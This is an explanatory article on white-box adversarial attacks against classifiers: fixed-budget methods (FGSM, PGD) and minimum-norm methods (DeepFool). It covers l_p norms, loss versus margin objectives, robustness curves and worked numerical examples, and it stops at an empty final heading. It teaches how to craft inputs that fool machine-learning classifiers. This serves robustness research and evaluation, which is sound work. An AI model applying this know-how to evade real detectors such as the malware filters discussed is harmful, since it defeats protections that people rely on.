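# Fast gradient sign method, PGD and DeepFool: adversarial attacks with a fixed budget and attacks that seek the smallest change

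## What the attacks need: a classifier, its gradient and a measure of change

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change can be too small for any viewer to see. For example, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the image-recognition network Inception v3 misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

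When the attacker can compute the model's gradients, the standard attacks fall into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within a set distance of the original input. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Both families need a classifier whose scores vary smoothly with its input, the gradient of those scores, and a way to measure the size of a change.

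### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes a list of n numbers, called features, and returns one of several classes. For a grey-scale image, the features are the pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network first computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

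Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the label is the first class. If that class is correct, the margin (the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit) is 2 − 1 = 1. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Points where it is zero form the decision boundary.

Training also needs a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. It would be 0.01 if the probability were 0.99, and 4.6 if the probability were 0.01.

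With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this form for the loss of logistic regression. With three or more classes, the loss can rise even when the margin also rises. For example, if the first class is correct, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give the right label with a loss of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.48, 0.52 and 0 give the wrong label with a lower loss of 0.73. An attack that raises the loss usually changes the label eventually, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label.

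### The gradient with respect to the input

Training adjusts the network's weights using the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, while the data stay fixed. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each input feature. These n derivatives form the input gradient, a term that also covers the derivatives of a single class score. Each entry is positive if raising that feature raises the loss and negative if raising it lowers the loss, and the entry's size is how fast the loss changes.

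That information is local. For a small change r, the loss at x + r is roughly the loss at x plus the sum, over all features, of the gradient entry times the change in that feature. Linearisation means approximating a function in this way, from its value and gradient at one point. The approximation is exact for a linear function and gets worse with distance for a curved one.

Backpropagation finds the input gradient in one forward and one backward pass, however many features the input has. Changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network would take over 150,000 runs for a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features. Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) illustrates with the function y = ln(x1) + x1·x2 − sin(x2) at the point (2, 5). The forward pass computes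 and stores ln 2, the product 10, sin 5 and the total, 11.652. The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at the output and applies the chain rule through each operation back to the inputs. The derivative with respect to x1 is 1/2 from the logarithm plus 5 from the product, which gives 5.5. The derivative with respect to x2 is 2 from the product plus −cos 5 from the sine, which gives 1.716.

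Reverse mode computes the full gradient with a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the function, whatever the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle. The 2015 survey puts the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives "often about 4 to 5". In the survey's test on one function of 50 variables, computing the full gradient took 1.96 times as long as running the function by reverse mode, and 28.63 times as long by nudging the inputs. Reverse mode does use more memory, because the backward pass needs the stored intermediate values.

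An input gradient takes less computation than the weight gradient used in training. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the incoming derivative by the layer's weights to get the derivative for the layer below, and by the layer's stored inputs to get the derivative for the weights. Training needs both products. An attack needs only the first, carried one step further, from the first hidden layer to the input, as *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) points out. Bu (2022), in *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation*, finds that each multiplication takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Including the forward pass, a weight gradient therefore takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone, and an input gradient about twice as many.

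Common attack software computed the weight gradients anyway, then discarded them. When Bu turned off this computation, the time for a 50-step PGD attack on 16 images with the ResNet50 network fell from 6.89 to 4.74 seconds in one library. Six libraries sped up by factors of 1.36 to 1.48, close to the predicted 1.5.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) notes that for large networks, especially language models, one extra backward pass per example can account for most of the computation needed to produce adversarial data. It proposes a linear model that predicts the input gradient from a hidden layer of the forward pass. This raised the number of successful one-step attacks per unit of time by 532%, although a smaller share of the attacks succeeded.

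### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, assume that the attacker knows the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Gradient attacks don't require the training data, because the architecture and weights are enough to run a backward pass. Few real attackers have even that much access, but defenders assume it because they want to know the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, either a label or a confidence score.

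Some classifiers have no useful gradient, even for an attacker with white-box access. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps from one value to another, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker can train a differentiable substitute and attack that instead.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, an untargeted attacker only has to close the gap of 1 between the first and second classes, while an attacker who wants the third class has to close a gap of 2. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen one. With two classes the attacks are the same, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) observe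 in *Adversarial Examples*, because there is only one wrong label. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. In computer security, a "targeted" attack may also be one aimed at a particular user or sample, so Biggio and Roli write "error-generic" and "error-specific" instead.

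### Measuring a change

Almost all of this work measures a change r = (r1, ..., rn) by an l_p norm, the p-th root of the sum of |ri|^p. The table gives the size of three changes under the four cases that matter: changing two features by (0.3, −0.4), changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image (784 features) by 0.1, and switching one pixel of that image from black to white.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4) | 784 pixels by 0.1 | One pixel by 1 |
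|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | number of features changed | 2 | 784 | 1 |
| l_1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 78.4 | 1 |
| l_2 | straight-line length | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| l_inf | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last two columns show that the choice of measure determines which change counts as smaller. Under l_inf the faint change to the whole image is a tenth the size of the single switched pixel, but under l_1 it is 78 times as large. The l_0 measure is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves its l_0 size the same. None of the four measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

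An l_p ball is the set of inputs within a given l_p distance of the original. In a fixed-budget attack, its radius is the budget, epsilon. With two features, the l_inf ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the l_2 ball is a disc, and the l_1 ball is a diamond, a square standing on one corner. The l_0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through the original point, because either feature may change by any amount, but not both. For the same epsilon, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. The difference is modest in two dimensions but grows with the number of features. In the 784-pixel image, a corner of the l_inf ball is 28 epsilon from the centre in a straight line.

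Each feature must also stay within its allowed range, a requirement called the box constraint. A pixel, for example, must stay between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). An l_inf ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.6, 0.5) runs from 0.1 to 1.1 in the first feature, so the box constraint cuts it off at 1. Setting both of a feature's limits to its current value prevents an attack from changing it, and Biggio and Roli suggest doing this for the background of a picture.

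One more tool connects the gradient to these distances. To a linear approximation, a change r alters a score with gradient w by w·r, the sum of the products wi·ri. How large can that sum get if r has an l_p norm of at most 1? By Hölder's inequality, a standard result, the answer is the l_q norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/inf counts as 0. This l_q norm is the dual norm. So l_inf pairs with l_1, and l_2 pairs with itself. Take w = (3, 4):

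- Under l_inf the best change is (1, 1), which moves every feature fully in the direction of its sign, and the score rises by 3 + 4 = 7, the l_1 norm of w.
- Under l_2 the best change points along w, at (0.6, 0.8), and the score rises by 5.
- Under l_1 the best change puts everything on the feature with the largest gradient, at (0, 1), and the score rises by 4, the l_inf norm of w.

For a budget of epsilon, multiply by epsilon. If the box cuts off the best change, the dual norm gives only an upper limit.

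### The two starting points of 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli recount that Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, tricked linear spam filters by changing a few words in each message. Spammers did best to start with the words with the largest weights. A linear filter's weights are its gradient, so attackers didn't have to compute the gradient separately. Nonlinear classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear detector of PDF malware.

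That confidence ended later the same year, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017). They lowered the detector's "malicious" score step by step, subject to a maximum distance from the original file, and moved the file back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step left it. They continued past the decision boundary because a defender can catch a file that has only just crossed it by shifting the threshold a little. In their PDF tests, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, five to ten additions almost always got the file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary.

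Neural networks seemed to resist much better, partly because the descent stalled. The final score g of these networks came from a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). That factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so the gradient nearly vanished where the network was confident. Biggio and colleagues restarted the descent by adding a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, which shows that a small gradient is weak evidence that a classifier is hard to fool.

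In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest l_2 change to an image that would produce a chosen label while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and expected that a new label would require visible changes to the object or its background. Because the problem is hard to solve directly, they minimised a weighted sum of the squared size of the change and the loss for the chosen label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within its limits. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples". Szegedy's group minimised distance, whereas the malware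 researchers had set a limit on it, and this difference still separates the two families of attack.

### Two small classifiers

Two small classifiers are simple enough to work through by hand. The two-feature example has two classes and the margin f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 3, with both features between 0 and 1. The decision boundary is the straight line 3x1 + 4x2 = 3. The input is x = (0.6, 0.5), where f = 1.8 + 2.0 − 3 = 0.8, so the classifier is right. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the margin is (3, 4) everywhere. The gradient of the loss points the opposite way and is shorter, (−0.93, −1.24) at this input.

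The curved example changes a single feature by an amount t, and its margin is m(t) = 0.01 − 0.3t + t². At t = 0 the margin is 0.01, so the classifier is right, but barely. The slope is −0.3 + 2t, which equals −0.3 at t = 0 but changes as t grows, so the gradient at the starting point describes this margin well only for small t.

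## Largest loss within a budget, or smallest change that alters the label

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and r the change, so that the classifier receives x + r. With L for the loss and epsilon for the budget, a fixed-budget attack tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(x + r, y), subject to ||r||_p ≤ epsilon and 0 ≤ xi + ri ≤ 1 for every feature i.

A minimum-norm attack tries to solve this one:

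minimise ||r||_p, subject to the label of x + r differing from y and 0 ≤ xi + ri ≤ 1 for every feature i.

The two problems go by different names. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call them the max-loss form and the min-radius form, while Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write of "constrained" and "optimized" perturbations. Liang and colleagues count the label as changed when the largest wrong logit is at least as large as the correct one, which means the margin at x + r is zero or negative. A tie then counts as a changed label, so the second problem has an exact answer on the decision boundary. Without that convention, an attacker who had just crossed the boundary could always find a slightly smaller change that also crossed it.

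Pushing an input further past the decision boundary takes a larger change, so an attacker has to trade the confidence of the mistake against the size of the change. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe fixed-budget and smallest-change attacks as two ways to settle this trade-off. A third way is to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss, as Szegedy's group did in 2013. In the form that Carlini and Wagner give, the attacker minimises c·||r||² plus the loss for the chosen label, where r is the change, while keeping the input within its allowed range. A larger c gives more weight to keeping the change small relative to changing the label, so the attacker has to search for the right value.

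In the two-feature example, where the margin is f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 3 and the input is (0.6, 0.5), the margin can replace the loss. The best change for a given c is then −(3, 4)/(2c). With c = 20, the change has a Euclidean length of 0.125 and the margin is still 0.175, so the attack fails. With c = 10, the length is 0.25 and the margin is −0.45, so the attack succeeds, but the change is larger than necessary. The midpoint of these two values, c = 15, gives a length of 0.167 and a margin of −0.033. The search converges to c = 15.625, where the length is 0.16 and the margin is 0. Liang and colleagues warn that a penalty doesn't guarantee a solution to the original problem, and the run with c = 20 is an example because it returns an input that still has the correct label.

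### Exact solutions for an affine classifier

An affine classifier has a margin of the form f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A change of size 1 can lower this margin by at most the dual norm ||w||_q, which gives the solution to both problems unless the box rules out the change needed. Without that restriction, the lowest margin within the budget is f(x) − epsilon·||w||_q, and the smallest change that brings the margin to zero has size |f(x)| / ||w||_q.

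Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the distance formula for the l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms. Under l_2 the change itself is −f(x)·w / ||w||_2², which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive by dropping a perpendicular from the input to the boundary. In the two-feature example f(x) is 0.8 and w is (3, 4), which gives these answers:

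| Norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest change | Its size | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 4 | (0, −0.2) | 0.20 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| l_2 | 5 | (−0.096, −0.128) | 0.16 | (0.504, 0.372) |
| l_inf | 7 | (−0.114, −0.114) | 0.114 | (0.486, 0.386) |

All three new inputs lie on the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 3, at different points.

For a fixed-budget attacker with an l_inf budget of 0.1, the best change is (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.7, to 0.1. The loss rises from 0.37 to 0.64, but the label stays correct, so the attack fails. With a budget of 0.2, the margin falls to −0.6, the loss reaches 1.04, and the attack succeeds. It ends well past the boundary because the attacker uses the whole budget to maximize the loss.

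The box can make the smallest allowed change larger than the formula's value. For the input (0, 0.9), the margin is 0.6 and the formula gives an l_inf distance of 0.6/7, or 0.086. But that change would push the first feature below zero, outside the box. Only the second feature can move in the direction that reduces the margin, so it has to fall by 0.6/4 = 0.15.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the correct one. The distance to each boundary is the gap in logits divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, and the attacker chooses the smallest distance. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. A class that trails by 1 with a weight difference of dual norm 2 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a weight difference of dual norm 10 is 0.2 away.

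The formula also shows that, for a two-class affine model, changing the norm can't change which of two inputs is closer to the boundary, provided the box doesn't interfere. Göpfert and colleagues point out that the distances under different norms differ only by a constant factor. In the example, every input's l_1 distance is 1.25 times its l_2 distance. When the boundary is curved, the order can depend on the norm. They build a set of points that all lie at l_2 distance 1 from a parabola but at various l_1 and l_inf distances from it.

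### Where the two problems agree, and how cross-entropy breaks the agreement

A fixed-budget attack can minimise the margin instead of maximising the loss. If the lowest margin within the budget is zero or negative, some input within epsilon of the original gets a wrong label, so the minimum norm is at most epsilon. If the lowest margin is positive, every allowed input keeps the correct label, so the minimum norm is larger than epsilon. Solving either problem exactly therefore determines whether a given budget is enough to change the label. In the two-feature example, the lowest margin under l_inf is 0.8 − 7·epsilon, which reaches zero when epsilon equals the minimum norm, 0.114.

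None of this depends on the classifier being affine. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove that, for any classifier, finding the lowest margin in the ball determines whether the ball contains an adversarial example. They also replace this search with a simpler one for each wrong class, in which the attacker maximises that class's logit minus the correct class's logit. The attacker then keeps the perturbation that gives the largest difference.

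With three or more classes, the change that gives the highest cross-entropy may leave the label correct even when another allowed change would make it wrong. In the earlier three-class example, the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) gave the right label but a higher loss than (0.48, 0.52, 0), which gave a wrong one. If the allowed changes can produce only these two outcomes, an attacker who maximises the loss picks the first and reports a failure. The margin is 0.29 in the first outcome and −0.08 in the second, so an attacker who minimises the margin picks the second and changes the label.

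Such cases occur only when the loss is between ln 2, or 0.69, and ln K, where K is the number of classes. In this range, the loss alone doesn't determine the label. If the loss is below ln 2, the correct class has a probability above 1/2, so the label must be right and the attack has failed. If the loss is above ln K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have more than 1/K and the label must be wrong. Liang and colleagues use ln K as a ceiling above which raising the loss gains their attack nothing. With two classes the range is empty. With three it extends to 1.10 and includes the losses of both outcomes above, 0.92 and 0.73. With 1,000 it extends to 6.91.

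Robey and colleagues give an example in which a correct prediction has a higher loss than a wrong one, and the gap grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that assigns probability 0.0011 to the correct class, 0.0009 to one rival and 0.001 to each of the others predicts the correct label with a loss of 6.8. If it instead assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to one rival, it predicts the wrong label with a loss of only 0.71.

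The same failure occurs in an ordinary linear classifier. In another example by Robey and colleagues, two features that can take any value produce the logits −x2, −x1 and x1. At the input (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier correctly predicts the first class. The l_2 budget is 0.8. The change (0, 0.8) gives the highest loss, 0.97. It lowers the first logit to 0.2 and leaves the others at 0, which makes both wrong classes almost as likely as the correct one but doesn't change the prediction. The change (0.57, 0.57) has the same length and a lower loss, 0.92, but the logits become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class. The affine formula gives a distance of 1/√2, or 0.71, to the nearest boundary, which is within the budget.

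Cross-entropy still works for training because the loss divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The bound holds because a wrong label always has a loss of at least ln 2. Training lowers the bound, and a low enough bound forces the error down too. An attacker raises the bound, which does not guarantee a wrong label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same argument and concludes that an attack on the loss can miss an adversarial example even when it finds the exact maximum.

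In practice, neither loss always gives the stronger attack, because attacks on neural networks rarely find the exact optimum of either. Liang and colleagues ran a variant of PGD with both losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an l_inf budget of 0.03. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classified correctly after the attack, was 69.4% with cross-entropy and 67.7% with the margin loss. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet photographs, under l_2, cross-entropy gave the stronger attack, with robust accuracy of 42.4% compared with 44.1% for the margin loss. Counting an image as misclassified if either attack succeeded lowered the figure to 40.9%, so each loss found adversarial examples that the other missed.

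### Success rates, distances and the robustness curve

For each input, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails at one budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance. Researchers usually report a success rate for the first and a mean or median distance for the second. Cinà and colleagues note that the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each l_2 distance by the l_2 norm of the input before averaging, so the 0.16 in the two-feature example becomes 0.16/0.78, or 0.20.

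"Success rate" has more than one definition. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly and an untargeted attack changes 54 of those 90 labels. The model still classifies 36 inputs correctly, so its robust accuracy is 36%. Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the success rate is 54/90, or 60%. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as 1 minus the success rate, so the success rate is 64%, because the ten original mistakes count as successes at distance zero.

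An attack that seeks the smallest change succeeds at a given budget if the distance it finds is no larger than that budget. Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack requires a search. Dong and colleagues run the attack repeatedly and use bisection to find the smallest epsilon at which it succeeds. In the two-feature example, the l_inf attack fails at 0.1 and succeeds at 0.2. It also succeeds at 0.15 and 0.125, then fails at 0.1125, so the distance lies between 0.1125 and 0.125. Each further budget tried halves the interval around the exact answer, 0.114, but requires another full attack.

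Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This holds for exact solutions, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. It can fail for an attack that always moves the full distance its budget allows in one step. In the curved example, with the margin m(t) = 0.01 − 0.3t + t², the label is wrong only for t between 0.038 and 0.262. With a budget of 0.3, such an attack lands beyond that range, where the margin is 0.01 again. The exact solution for the same budget stops at t = 0.15, where the margin is −0.0125. A similar effect occurs in real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method couldn't fool some classifiers on every image even at very large budgets, so for their comparison they used the smallest epsilon that made the classifier wrong on 90% of the images.

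Knowing each input's distance, the size of the smallest change that succeeds, is enough to draw the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve's height at epsilon as the share of inputs whose distance is larger than epsilon. Take five inputs with distances of 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, where the model already gets the first one wrong. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy, 80%, and drops by 20 percentage points at each of the other four distances, reaching zero at 0.20. Göpfert and colleagues plot the share of errors instead, so their curves rise.

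A single budget gives only one point on this curve, so the choice of budget can determine which model looks more robust. Suppose a second model has a distance of 0.06 for all five inputs. At a budget of 0.05, its robust accuracy is 100% and the first model's is 40%. At 0.07, its robust accuracy is 0% and the first model's is still 40%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) uses a similar pair of classifiers to argue that no single budget is enough.

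### Why attacks can only overestimate robustness

A successful attack produces an input that anyone can check by running the classifier on it. A failed attack means either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the search missed it. For an affine classifier, the failure at a budget of 0.1 proves that none exists within that budget, because the formula gives the exact optimum. For a neural network, the loss can have many separate peaks and the decision boundary can bend in many places, so following the gradient may lead to a poor solution to either problem.

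Both kinds of attack can make a model look more robust than it is, but never less. A minimum-norm attack can overestimate the smallest distance to an adversarial example, but it can't underestimate it because the input it returns really does have a wrong label. A fixed-budget attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real. In the table, an attack on the five inputs above finds distances of 0, 0.04, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20, two of which are too large.

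| Budget | True robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

The measured curve never falls below the true one. Scionis and colleagues observe that high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that it's impossible to tell which from the number alone. An attack can be weak because it stops too early. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard evaluation package, past its default number of steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and a similar number of ImageNet images. The best solution often came after the default run would have stopped.

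Running more attacks can only improve the estimate, because the evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any attack has found for each input. Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues both build their reference curves this way. Even the combined curve is an upper limit on robustness, and it is not guaranteed to be close to the true value.

A lower limit requires a proof. Carlini and Wagner note that proofs are much harder to obtain, and that those available when they wrote relied on approximations. Liang and colleagues describe two methods. Mixed-integer programming, which searches exhaustively over the on-off states of a network's units, solves the minimum-norm problem exactly for some small networks. For larger ones, researchers calculate a value that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the ball. If that value is positive, the ball contains no adversarial example. If attacks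 leave 60% of inputs correctly classified and proofs guarantee 45%, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

### A changed label and a wrong label

Both problems, as stated above, compare the new label with the correct one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead define DeepFool's target as the smallest change that alters the predicted label, whether or not that prediction was correct. The two definitions differ only for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

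Suppose the input (0.6, 0.5) in the two-feature example really belongs to the other class. The classifier is already wrong, so the smallest change that makes it wrong is 0. DeepFool's definition still gives 0.16 in l_2, and a step just past the boundary produces an "adversarial" input that the classifier labels correctly. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that this can happen under any definition based on a changed prediction.

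This choice affects reported averages. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the easiest attack needs no change for the 20% of inputs that are already misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged DeepFool's distances over whole test sets, including one for CaffeNet, an image network with an error rate of 42.6%. Measuring against the correct label would have given each of those mistakes a distance of zero and lowered the average. The robustness curve also starts at the ordinary accuracy under the correct-label definition, but at 100% under the changed-prediction definition. Göpfert and colleagues call the second version the margin curve.

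A stricter definition compares the new prediction with the correct label of the altered input, which may differ from the label of the original. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) recommend this definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. If a change turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is right, but the usual definition counts the answer as an error. The stricter definition is hard to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains, altered inputs usually come without labels of their own. Diochnos and colleagues show that all three definitions coincide if the classifier is right on the original input and no change within the budget alters the true class. Evaluators can check the first condition for each input, but they usually have to keep the budget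 small and assume the second holds.

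## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a fixed-budget attack that takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it as a faster way to find adversarial examples than the L-BFGS search that Szegedy's group had used. It needs only one input gradient:

new input = clip(x + epsilon · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x, and "clip" sets any feature outside its allowed range to the nearest limit.

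### Deriving the step

The highest loss in an l_inf ball is hard to find for a neural network, so the attack solves an easier problem. It replaces the loss with its linearisation at x:

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g1·r1 + ... + gn·rn

The attacker then makes the right-hand side as large as possible while keeping every ri between −epsilon and epsilon. This limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can choose each ri without considering the others. The best choice is +epsilon if gi is positive and −epsilon if gi is negative. If gi is zero, moving the feature does not change the predicted loss, and the sign function returns 0, which leaves the feature unchanged. The predicted rise in the loss is epsilon times the l_1 norm of g, as in the affine solution.

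The size of gi affects how much the loss rises, but not how far the feature moves. In the two-feature example, where the gradient of the loss is (−0.93, −1.24), both features fall by the full budget. A gradient of (−0.001, −1.24) would have given the same step. The l_inf norm measures only the largest change, so moving one feature less would not let another move further. That's why FGSM covers a whole image with faint noise.

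Clipping keeps the solution optimal for the linearised loss, because the box, like the budget, limits each feature separately. With a budget of 0.1, the attack moves the input (0, 0.9) to (−0.1, 0.8), and clipping changes this to (0, 0.8). The margin falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the lowest value the attacker can reach.

Under l_2, all the features share one budget, so the attacker changes the features with larger gradients more. The best step is epsilon · g/||g||_2. In the two-feature example with a budget of 0.2, this is (−0.12, −0.16), and the margin falls to −0.2. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, prefer this version because the visibility of a change also depends on how many pixels it affects. Clipping can make the l_2 step suboptimal by leaving part of the budget unused when it could have gone to other features.

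For p between 2 and infinity, the best step lies between the l_2 step and the sign step. Each feature moves in the direction of the sign of its gradient, by an amount proportional to |gi| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With p = 2 the power is 1, which gives the l_2 step. With p = 3 it is 1/2, so a feature with four times the gradient moves twice as far. As p grows, the power approaches 0 and the step approaches the sign step.

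### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Most of their networks used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

| Model | Data | Budget | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
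| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that almost every pixel is either ink or background, so people can still read the altered digits. The budget could be much smaller on photographs. With a budget of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, they changed the label that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet gave to one photograph.

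For logistic regression, the method finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, provided the limits on pixel values don't interfere. This is because the margin is an affine function of the input, and lowering the margin always raises the loss. In one test on a logistic regression model that classified images as 3s or 7s, an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

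### The linearity argument

Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, in four steps:

1. A classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its features. An 8-bit image can't record differences below 1/255 of the range. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so it stays the same however many pixels there are.
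2. In a linear model with weights w, the change epsilon · sign(w) raises the score by epsilon·m·n, where n is the number of features and m is the average absolute weight.
3. With enough features, many tiny changes therefore add up to a large change in the score.
4. Neural networks behave almost linearly, because their designers chose units that make them easy to train. The same kind of change should therefore fool them too.

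Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and every weight has an absolute value of 0.1. The score then rises by 0.78 with 784 features and by 150.5 with 150,528. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because most of the changes it makes to the score cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical change in the score is 0.03 with 784 features and 0.39 with 150,528.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. If different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, the same change should raise the loss in all of them. They made adversarial examples with a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a stored point. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the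 same class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and the radial basis function network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

The fourth step can fail on a curved model, because the gradient at x may not describe the loss across the whole ball. In the curved example, the margin is m(t) = 0.01 − 0.3t + t². With a budget of 0.3, FGSM moves to t = 0.3, where the linearisation predicts a margin of 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 and a wrong label. But the squared term adds 0.09, so the true margin is 0.01 and the label is still correct. The slope changes sign at t = 0.15, so the second half of the step undoes the first. A step of 0.1 would have succeeded, with a margin of −0.01. An attacker can try several step lengths, or take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as PGD does.

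### What later work says about the argument

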